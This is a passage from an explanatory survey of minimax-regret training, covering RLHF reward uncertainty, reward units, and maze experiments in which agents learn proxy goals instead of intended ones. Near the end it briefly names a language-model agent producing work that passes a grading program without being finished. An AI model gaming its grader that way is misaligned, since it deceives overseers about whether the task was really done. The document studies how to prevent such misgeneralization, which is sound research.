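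A designer who wants both kinds of protection must therefore check the reward in some distinguishing levels. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method for using such checks. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats each reward as evidence about a single reward that should work in all of them. Including one maze with the cheese away from the corner would help separate the two goals.

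### Language models and disagreeing users

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to this problem. For each prompt, the method covers all sets of scores whose total difference from the reward model's scores is at most δ. It measures regret against the best choice of responses under the same scores.

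Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1 and 0.6, and δ is 1.

| Rule | Chance of giving the higher-scoring response | Lowest possible average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Minimax regret | 70% | 0.18 | 0.42 |

When a model chooses between two responses whose scores may be wrong, the worst case for its average score is a large error in the score of the response it gives more often. Under maximin, the model therefore gives each response half the time, even though one has a higher score. Under minimax regret, the model also gives both responses, but it gives the higher-scoring one more often.

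Wang and colleagues prove that minimax regret achieves at least as much true reward as maximin if the reward model ranks the responses correctly. But under that condition, the best policy is to always give the top-ranked response, so the theorem is a reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin, but not a reason to distrust the scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters, using a separate reward model to stand in for true quality. The regret method raised quality by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 0.79 for maximin and 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods. The regret method increases δ as the language model moves away from its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. A simpler version reached only 1.17, so the improvement depends on the details of the algorithm. They also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ,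 and a developer might not have such a good estimate of true quality.

Users may also want different things, so there may be no single correct reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers learning a reward model for each type of user and averaging them. *MPO* (2025) describes a maximin alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, which prioritizes the lowest reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses minimax regret to train one language model for people with different preferences. The method first sorts people into types according to their choices and trains a model for each type. It then trains a shared model for everyone. A type's regret is how much worse the shared model does than that type's own model, measured by that type's reward. Training repeatedly gives more weight to the types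 with the highest regret.

The experiments tested the method on simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries. The table shows the regret for each country, with negative values counted as 0.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| One model trained on all the data | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the models for each type | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |

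In a second test, with simulated personality types, the largest regret was 3.44 for minimax regret, 4.14 for the single model and 6.26 for the equal mixture. The benchmark for regret is the model for each type, so these figures depend on those models being good. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously rather than falling into a few distinct types.

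Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups*, prefer regret for much the same reason as Agarwal and Zhang. If one group always has a higher loss than the others, minimizing the worst group's loss can mean ignoring the rest.

### The choice of units

Comparing regrets under different reward functions requires a common unit. Suppose a designer doesn't know which of two reward functions is correct and must choose between policies P and Q.

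| Policy | Return, reward 1 | Return, reward 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret, reward 2 multiplied by 10 | Largest regret, both rewards normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret picks P. If the designer multiplies reward 2 by 10, Q's return under it rises to 8, and minimax regret picks Q. Yet the goal is the same, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. If the designer has no reason to equate a unit of reward 1 with a unit of reward 2, the choice between P and Q is arbitrary.

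Adding a constant to every policy's return under one reward function doesn't change any policy's regret, because the best policy's return changes by the same amount. The designer has to add the constant to the whole return, though, because adding 0.01 to the reward at every step could favor policies that make an episode last longer.

Normalizing rescales each reward function so that the worst available policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Here it raises Q's return under reward 2 from 0.8 to 1, and the policies tie on maximum regret. With only two policies, normalizing always produces this tie if each policy is better under one of the reward functions. A trivial difference under one reward then counts as much as a disastrous one under the other.

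Normalizing also gives unchosen options another way to affect the choice. Suppose a third policy, Z, earns 0 under reward 1 and −3.2 under reward 2. Without normalizing, Z can't affect the comparison between P and Q, because it is never the best policy. Normalizing with Z included widens the range of reward 2 from 0.8 to 4, so P's regret under reward 2 falls from 1 to 0.2, which breaks the tie in P's favor.

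Normalizing works better when there is only one true reward function. For example, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides a learned rule's worst-case regret by the largest range of the true reward, so the result doesn't depend on the true reward's units.

Expected value and maximin also depend on units. The table shows how often each rule uses P if the designer can randomize.

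| Rule | Original rewards | Reward 2 multiplied by 10 | 1 added to reward 2 | Both rewards normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at even odds | 100% | 0% | 100% | Any share |
| Maximin | 44% | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| Minimax regret | 56% | 11% | 56% | 50% |

Under expected value, multiplying reward 2 by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the odds that it is correct by 10, so the choice shifts toward Q. Maximin shifts toward P instead, because even a small chance of choosing Q now brings a good return under reward 2.

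Adding a constant to one of the candidate reward functions can change maximin's choice of policy but not minimax regret's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem in their own worst-case planning and concluded that rewards need a reference point. They tried three, and the average behavior in the training environment worked best. Minimax regret already has a reference point, which is the best return available under each reward function.

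This distinction matters for language models trained on human comparisons. In the standard model of these comparisons, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so comparisons can't reveal whether one type of user's rewards are all 5 points higher than another's. Those extra 5 points would lower that type's priority under a maximin rule but wouldn't affect minimax regret.

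Comparisons set a scale for reward, but that scale may not reflect how much users care. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a 73 percent chance of choosing the higher-reward response, and a difference of 2 to an 88 percent chance. Users who choose more consistently therefore get larger differences in reward and can have larger regrets, even if they don't care much which response they get.

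A designer can set a common scale for a single user's rewards by asking about gambles, as Regan and Boutilier suggest for their questions. The user might choose between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, which would place every reward on a scale between those two. This doesn't establish how one user's scale compares with another's, so a designer who combines several users' rewards still has to judge that.

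When the reward function is known and the agent can see the level, the units of reward matter less. If the designer multiplies the reward by 10 in large mazes only, a policy with no regret still has none. But an imperfect policy's regret in large mazes becomes ten times as high, so the adversary will choose those mazes more often. The choice of units then affects which mistakes training corrects first.

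## Experiments on regret-based training and learned goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theorems by training simulated mice in three grid worlds. They chose a proxy goal for each world in advance and controlled the share of training levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. They could then measure how rare those levels could become under each training method before the mouse learned the proxy goal.

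### The three worlds

Every level is a 13-by-13 maze in which each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The mouse moves one square at a time for at most 128 steps. Its network takes the whole maze as input, so the experiments test the case with no irreducible regret.

| World | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Levels where the goals mostly agree | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
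| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third world, a mouse with 3 keys and 10 chests should collect every key, because each one opens a chest. With 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that collects every key wastes time on those it can't use. The division between the two kinds of level is only approximate here, since the extra keys sometimes lie on the best route anyway.

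Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tested 0 and 1 for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in keys and chests. They then measured each mouse's average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

A low return on distinguishing levels could mean that the mouse had the wrong goal or was incompetent. The researchers therefore also tested the mice on ordinary levels and scored them on the proxy goal. The mice that did badly on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones, and they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. This is the pattern expected from goal misgeneralization.

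### Three ways to choose training levels

Domain randomization, a standard form of expected-value training, runs the mouse in a batch of random mazes, updates its network and generates a new batch. Each batch had 256 parallel runs of 128 steps. If each run used one new maze, 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million mazes. At the lowest positive share of distinguishing mazes, training would have included only about 16 of them.

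Robust prioritized level replay adds a store of 4,096 mazes. In each cycle, the program does one of two things:

- About two-thirds of the time, it generates new mazes and runs the mouse in them without training it. It estimates the mouse's regret in each maze and keeps the mazes with the highest estimates.
- The rest of the time, it trains the mouse on mazes from the store and updates their regret estimates. It favors mazes with high regret but gives some weight to those it has not used recently.

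This method can train the mouse on a rare maze many times, but it has to find that maze first, because it draws new mazes from the same distribution as domain randomization.

ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, adds a third step. After each round of training on stored mazes, the program makes 12 small random edits to each maze, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It runs the mouse in the edited mazes and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or the dish or changed the number of keys or chests. The edits could therefore produce many similar mazes from one distinguishing maze but could not make an ordinary maze distinguishing.

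All three methods used the same number of steps to update the network. The regret-based methods also needed extra runs to estimate regret, so they took about twice as long, or roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese worlds.

### Two estimates of regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the mouse's recent average return in each maze against two benchmarks.

The first is the exact best return. In the cheese worlds, a graph algorithm finds the shortest path to the cheese. If the path has d steps, the best return is 0.999 to the power d − 1, so it is about 0.98 when the cheese is 20 steps away. In keys and chests, a program compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects. Few designers could compute the exact best return for a realistic task, because they would need a program that already solves every level.

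The second benchmark is the highest return the mouse has earned in that maze. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by accident in one run out of 50. The benchmark is then close to 1 and the average return is about 0.02, so the estimated regret is about 0.98, which is nearly correct. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, the benchmark and the estimated regret are both 0. This method can therefore detect the wrong goal only in mazes where the mouse has already reached the cheese by accident.

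### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

With domain randomization, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner world and in keys and chests unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 percent of training. In the dish world, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had found that 2 percent was enough in a simple platform game, so the threshold varies widely between tasks.

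In the corner world, every regret-based method taught the intended goal at a 1 percent share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact benchmark did well in all three worlds at every positive share, including 0.00001. Prioritized replay with the highest-return benchmark was generally the weakest regret-based method, but it too could succeed at shares where domain randomization failed.

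The theory seems to explain this result. In nearly every setting, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training distribution. But it chose them less often as they became rarer, and with most methods the mouse still learned the wrong goal when their share of the training distribution fell below some threshold. Theorem 2 has no such threshold, because it assumes an adversary that can always find the level with the highest regret.

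ACCEL did worse when edited copies of a rare maze no longer inherited the feature that made it useful. In that version, the last edit made each maze distinguishing with the same probability as in the original training distribution. A version that mixed the two kinds of editing performed between the other two.

These results are averages over random test mazes, which can hide failures in particular mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested one mouse from each corner-world setting with the cheese in 122 different positions, keeping the walls and starting point fixed. Mice trained with the stronger methods found the cheese in more positions, but some still failed to find it in others. A mouse with such failures does not meet the condition of Theorem 2, however high its average return.

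### Other explanations for the gap

In the dish world, longer training only partly closed the gap between domain randomization and the regret-based methods. At a share of 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Doubling its training time to match the compute used by the regret-based methods would therefore not have been enough to close the gap.

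The form of the input mattered more. In the main experiments with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encouraged the proxy goal by giving the network the position of the dish in six layers of input and the position of the cheese in only one. When the dish also had only one layer, every method was fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization, even at low shares. Adding layers made domain randomization much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

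Theorem 1 leaves open whether expected-value training will find a policy with the wrong goal, and this result suggests that the answer depends partly on which goal is easier for the network to learn. The result also means that the size of the gap in the dish world reflects a deliberate choice by the experimenters. The regret-based methods had the advantage of depending less on that choice.

Another experiment tested whether the mouse could generalize beyond the levels available to the adversary. The distinguishing training mazes placed the cheese only within a square region around the top left corner, while the test mazes placed it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods made the distinguishing mazes more common in training, and in some cases the mouse learned to find cheese throughout the maze. This is encouraging because the theorem offers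 no guarantee for levels the adversary can't choose.

### A share of zero

When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, domain randomization and prioritized replay could not find any, and the main version of ACCEL could not create any. All three methods produced mice with the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese to a random square, or switch whether keys or chests were scarce. With these changes, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even at a share of zero, and it could then prevent goal misgeneralization.

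This version works only if the designer lets the adversary change the relevant feature. In a maze with three kinds of object, moving the cheese is an obvious change to allow. If the designer had fixed the cheese's position, the adversary could not have exposed the corner-seeking mouse by rearranging the walls.

### Why the highest return misleads in keys and chests

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the highest return seen so far as its benchmark. This is because the mouse rarely earns a high return by accident in distinguishing levels, which have only 3 chests. Lucky runs are more common in ordinary levels, which have 10.

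An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the adversary's choice. The mouse can open at most 3 chests in either level, so the best possible return in both is slightly below 3.

| Level | Best possible return | Highest return seen | Current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

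With the exact benchmark, the adversary picks the first level, where the mouse's habit of collecting keys reduces its return, but with the estimate it picks the second. This error can persist because, if the mouse rarely trains on levels like the first, it has few chances to earn the higher return that would correct the estimate.

Domain randomization does not have this problem, because it supplies distinguishing levels at a fixed rate regardless of the mouse's returns. The problem was even worse with ACCEL than with prioritized replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because its edits could multiply the wrong levels. A stronger adversary is therefore safer only if it estimates regret well enough.

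### How maximin training collapsed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also converted prioritized replay and two versions of ACCEL to maximin by storing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. They tested these methods in the corner world and in keys and chests, where the mice failed even on ordinary levels.

In the corner world, walls cut off the cheese in about 18 percent of the generator's ordinary mazes. In the maximin adversary's store, the figure was about 80 percent for most training distributions. It fell to about 50 percent as distinguishing levels became more common, probably because random walls are less likely to cut off cheese in the middle of a maze than in a corner. The rest of the store also filled with mazes where the mouse earned nothing. Reinforcement learning needs some variation in reward, and these mice's rewards barely varied.

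Training therefore failed before the choice of goal became relevant. The regret-based methods, by contrast, quickly removed unsolvable mazes from their stores.

### What common regret estimates measure

Most research on regret-based training uses cheaper estimates than the exact benchmark. Two are especially common, and both rely on a value network, which predicts the agent's future return from its current situation:

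- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return seen in a level and subtracts the value network's predictions, averaged over a run.
- Positive value loss measures how much better the agent did than the value network predicted, and counts any disappointment as zero.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether these estimates pick out useful levels. Their simulated robot steered toward a target using only distance readings from a laser sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved, and compared the estimates for each level with the robot's success rate on it.

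Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with how much the robot could still learn from a level. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Much of the training went to levels the robot could already solve, although the adversary was meant to find levels where it failed. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause, because it predicts poorly when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

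They also tested the robot's failure rate on levels known to be solvable, a score close to exact regret. It did well, but the same score did badly when they included unsolvable levels, because the robot always fails those levels and so they get the highest score. True regret is zero on unsolvable levels, so the bad result is not evidence against regret itself.

The findings apply only partly to the mouse experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the mouse's measured average return instead of a value network's prediction, and the mouse could see the whole maze. Their adversaries found distinguishing levels in most settings. But both studies suggest that some methods described as minimizing regret do so only loosely, and the quality of the regret estimate matters at least as much as the choice of objective.

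### Learnability as a rival target

Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, works as follows:

1. The program generates several thousand random levels and runs the agent in each to measure its success rate.
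2. It stores the levels with the highest learnability, typically the top 1,000 out of 5,000.
3. It trains the agent for a while on a mixture of stored levels and new random ones, usually half of each.
4. It discards the store and starts again.

To compare methods, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and retested that agent on them. Agents trained by learnability were more robust on these levels than those trained by prioritized replay, ACCEL or domain randomization. In the single-robot task, all methods did about equally well on average over the whole sample, so the advantage was mainly on each agent's hardest levels.

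Learnability has practical appeal because an agent that never earns a reward in a level has little to learn from it. But it has a serious weakness when the concern is goal misgeneralization. The table shows both scores for a solvable maze with cheese worth 1, ignoring discounting.

| Chance that the mouse reaches the cheese | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
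| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that nearly always runs to an empty corner of a maze has very high regret there, but the maze's learnability is no higher than that of a maze the mouse has almost mastered. If the mouse never reaches the cheese, learnability is zero. Learnability could therefore be low in every level even though the agent has the wrong goal, so no result like Theorem 2 can hold for learnability.

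Learnability does not avoid irreducible regret either. In the room with two identical doors, the mouse succeeds half the time however long it trains, so the room's learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible value. A regret-seeking adversary would at least choose a maze in which the mouse always misses the cheese over this room. Sampling for Learnability also includes random levels, which should keep training from stalling completely, as they would if a designer added them to regret-based training.

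Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that learnability had not been studied as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. They think it might help to the extent that it puts more distinguishing levels into training. That seems most likely when the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, which is also when the highest-return benchmark works.

### Newer estimates of regret

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to positive value loss, based on the errors of a model trained to predict what will happen after each of the agent's actions. It treats large errors as a sign that the agent has more to learn. The method also favors levels where training seems to make other levels easier for the agent. After the same number of updates, it solved 22 percent more unfamiliar mazes than ACCEL, and training took only 6 percent longer.

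This may measure difficulty better without being any better at detecting wrong goals. A corner-seeking mouse could accurately predict what happens as it walks past the cheese, so the new term would be small in exactly the mazes that reveal its goal.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic flaw in positive value loss. The measure ignores results that are worse than expected, which hard levels tend to produce. The same flaw could hide goal misgeneralization. If a mouse's value network predicts a reward in the corner and the corner is empty, the mouse does worse than predicted, and the shortfall adds nothing to the regret estimate.

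Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, estimates regret from drops in the return that the value network predicts. If the network predicts a return of 0.8 at a junction and only 0.2 a few steps later, the drop of 0.6 suggests that the agent made a mistake, since a better choice could probably have earned the 0.8. If the value network is exact and the level has no randomness, the method's basic formula gives a lower bound on true regret. With a learned value network, the estimate can be too high.

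Mead and colleagues tested the measure in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can reach the target without the key, but in a few it must fetch the key first. These few resemble distinguishing levels because they expose a shortcoming that doesn't show up in the others. On test mazes that required the key, prioritized replay with either of the older estimates did very badly, and Sampling for Learnability also did poorly. Prioritized replay with the new estimate did much better.

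They also trained an adversary to build each maze while the agent explored it, so that the adversary got feedback on each part instead of one score at the end. This method did better still, especially when the training mazes grew from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, sizes at which random generation seldom produces a useful maze. It took about four times as long to train.

The new measure can still fail to detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal. To avoid rewarding the adversary for impossible mazes, Mead and colleagues set a maze's score to zero if the agent has never solved it. If a mouse never reaches cheese outside the corner, every maze with cheese elsewhere would therefore score zero. Telling impossible mazes apart from possible ones the agent has never solved seems to require solutions from another source, such as a solver, a second agent or a human demonstration.

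### Whether training converges

Earlier guarantees, including PAIRED's, apply only once the agent and the adversary have reached an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) contains the first proof that a training algorithm of this kind converges.

The adversary assigns a probability to each level in a fixed, finite set. It raises the probability of levels with high regret, and a bonus for spreading its choices keeps it from settling on a single level. It learns much faster than the agent, so it is always close to its best response to the agent. Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a policy that no small change to the network would noticeably improve against that adversary.

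This is weaker than Theorem 2 requires. A policy that no small change improves could still have high regret if correcting its goal would take a large change. The proof also shows only that the algorithm reaches such a policy at some point in training, not that it ends there. The practical version replaces low-scoring levels with new ones and uses a different learning algorithm from the one in the proof, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

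The results still support using regret where a program can compute it. In simple mazes with an exact benchmark, the regret version of the method was by far the most robust on each agent's worst solvable levels. In a harder set of grid worlds without an exact benchmark, the method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. Monette and colleagues estimated regret there with positive value loss, so the comparison shows that learnability beat a poor estimate of regret, which is consistent with Rutherford and colleagues' findings.

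### Levels written by language models

Some systems from 2026 use language models to write training levels as computer programs, which gives the adversary far more freedom than moving walls. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for Craftax, a survival game with crafting and combat. Their system picks an earlier level by its learnability and has a language model write a variation on it. The trained agent is a conventional game-playing network. Its average return was 17 percent higher than the best competing method's, and it sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won.

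Mitsides and colleagues encountered a problem closely related to goal misgeneralization. Each new level had its own objective, but the game also rewarded easy tasks such as collecting food, and the agent pursued those instead. A low success rate could then mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was ignoring the objective, and learnability alone could not distinguish the two. They solved this by adding a large bonus for completing the objective, set to at least twice the agent's usual return in the main game.

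In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had a language model write both the levels and the programs that solve them. Their adversary looks for the levels with the lowest success rate, so the objective is maximin. To keep the adversary from winning with impossible levels, they rely on handwritten checks that each maze has a solution. For future work, they suggest using regret to avoid unsolvable levels.

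### From grid worlds to language-model agents

Developers have begun to use regret to train language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes regret and learnability as signals that can serve the same purpose when a system builds its own training environments. In *SPADE* (2026), one language model designs tasks and another tries to solve them. The designer also writes a short hint for each task, and its reward depends on how much the hint raises the solver's return.

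The hint serves the same role as the second agent in PAIRED. A task that the solver completes only with the hint has high regret, while a task that it fails either way gives the designer little reward. This provides a benchmark without knowing the best possible return. But the same language model writes the task and the hint, so it might miss a wrong goal that it shares with the solver. A hint might also contain information the solver could not have found, which would make the resulting regret irreducible.

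*SPADE* reports results on reasoning benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Higher scores on these benchmarks show that the solver became more capable, but not whether it would pursue the intended goal when a proxy goal would require different behavior.

The mouse experiments do address that question, with advantages that would be hard to reproduce with a language model. The experimenters knew both goals, could set the share of distinguishing levels to any value, and could compute the exact regret in every maze. This let them show that changing how training selects levels changes which goal the agent learns. That is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorems can work in real neural networks, though the ones tested were small.

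The maze experiment is much weaker evidence about how well the mechanism would work for a language-model agent. The mouse learned its goal entirely from rewards in mazes, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits and knowledge from a vast amount of text. That background could help the model infer from its instructions that the cheese matters and the corner does not. It could also give the model proxy goals that no designer thought to test for, such as producing work that passes the grading program without being finished.

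The set of possible levels is also far less clear. A maze has walls, a starting point and a few objects, and the random edits could reach nearly all of its variations. For an agent that writes software or handles email, a distinguishing level might depend on an unusual request, a missing file or a colleague's mistake. A language model can generate such situations more easily than random edits can, but the designer would still need a correct reward for each one.

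An informative experiment would give a language-model agent a known proxy goal, make the tasks that expose it rare, and compare regret-based, learnability-based and random task selection at several proportions of those tasks. It would have to score the agent on both the proxy goal and the intended goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. If the tasks had a known best solution, as small programming problems with a complete set of tests do, experimenters could also calculate exact regret and tell whether a failure came from the objective or from the regret estimate.
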